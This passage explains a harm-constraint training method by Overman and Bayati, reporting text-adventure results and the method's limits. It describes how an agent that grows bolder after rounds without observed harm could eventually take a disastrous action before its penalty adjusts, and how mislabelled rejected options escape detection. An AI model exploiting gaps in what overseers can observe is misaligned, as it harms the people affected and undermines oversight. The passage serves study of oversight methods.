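Overman and Bayati used a loss of this kind in their other experiment, on text adventure games. At each step, a model counted the ethical violations in every available action, and the loss was how many more violations the chosen action had than the action with the fewest. In one game, an agent that ignored the overseers committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the agent's average reward fell from 54 to 49.

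The comparison is possible there because the model can read all the options and label whether each involves lying or stealing. If the model mislabels an option the agent doesn't take, nothing later in the game will reveal the error. When the harm comes from distant consequences, as with a release, reading a description of the rejected option is not enough to count the harm it would have caused.

The method also needs to observe harm to adjust, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable information about harm is often sparse or comes from a fallible judge. They add that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If overseers barely distinguish a disastrous action from the baseline, an agent that grows bolder after every round without observed harm will eventually try it, and λ will rise only after the disaster.
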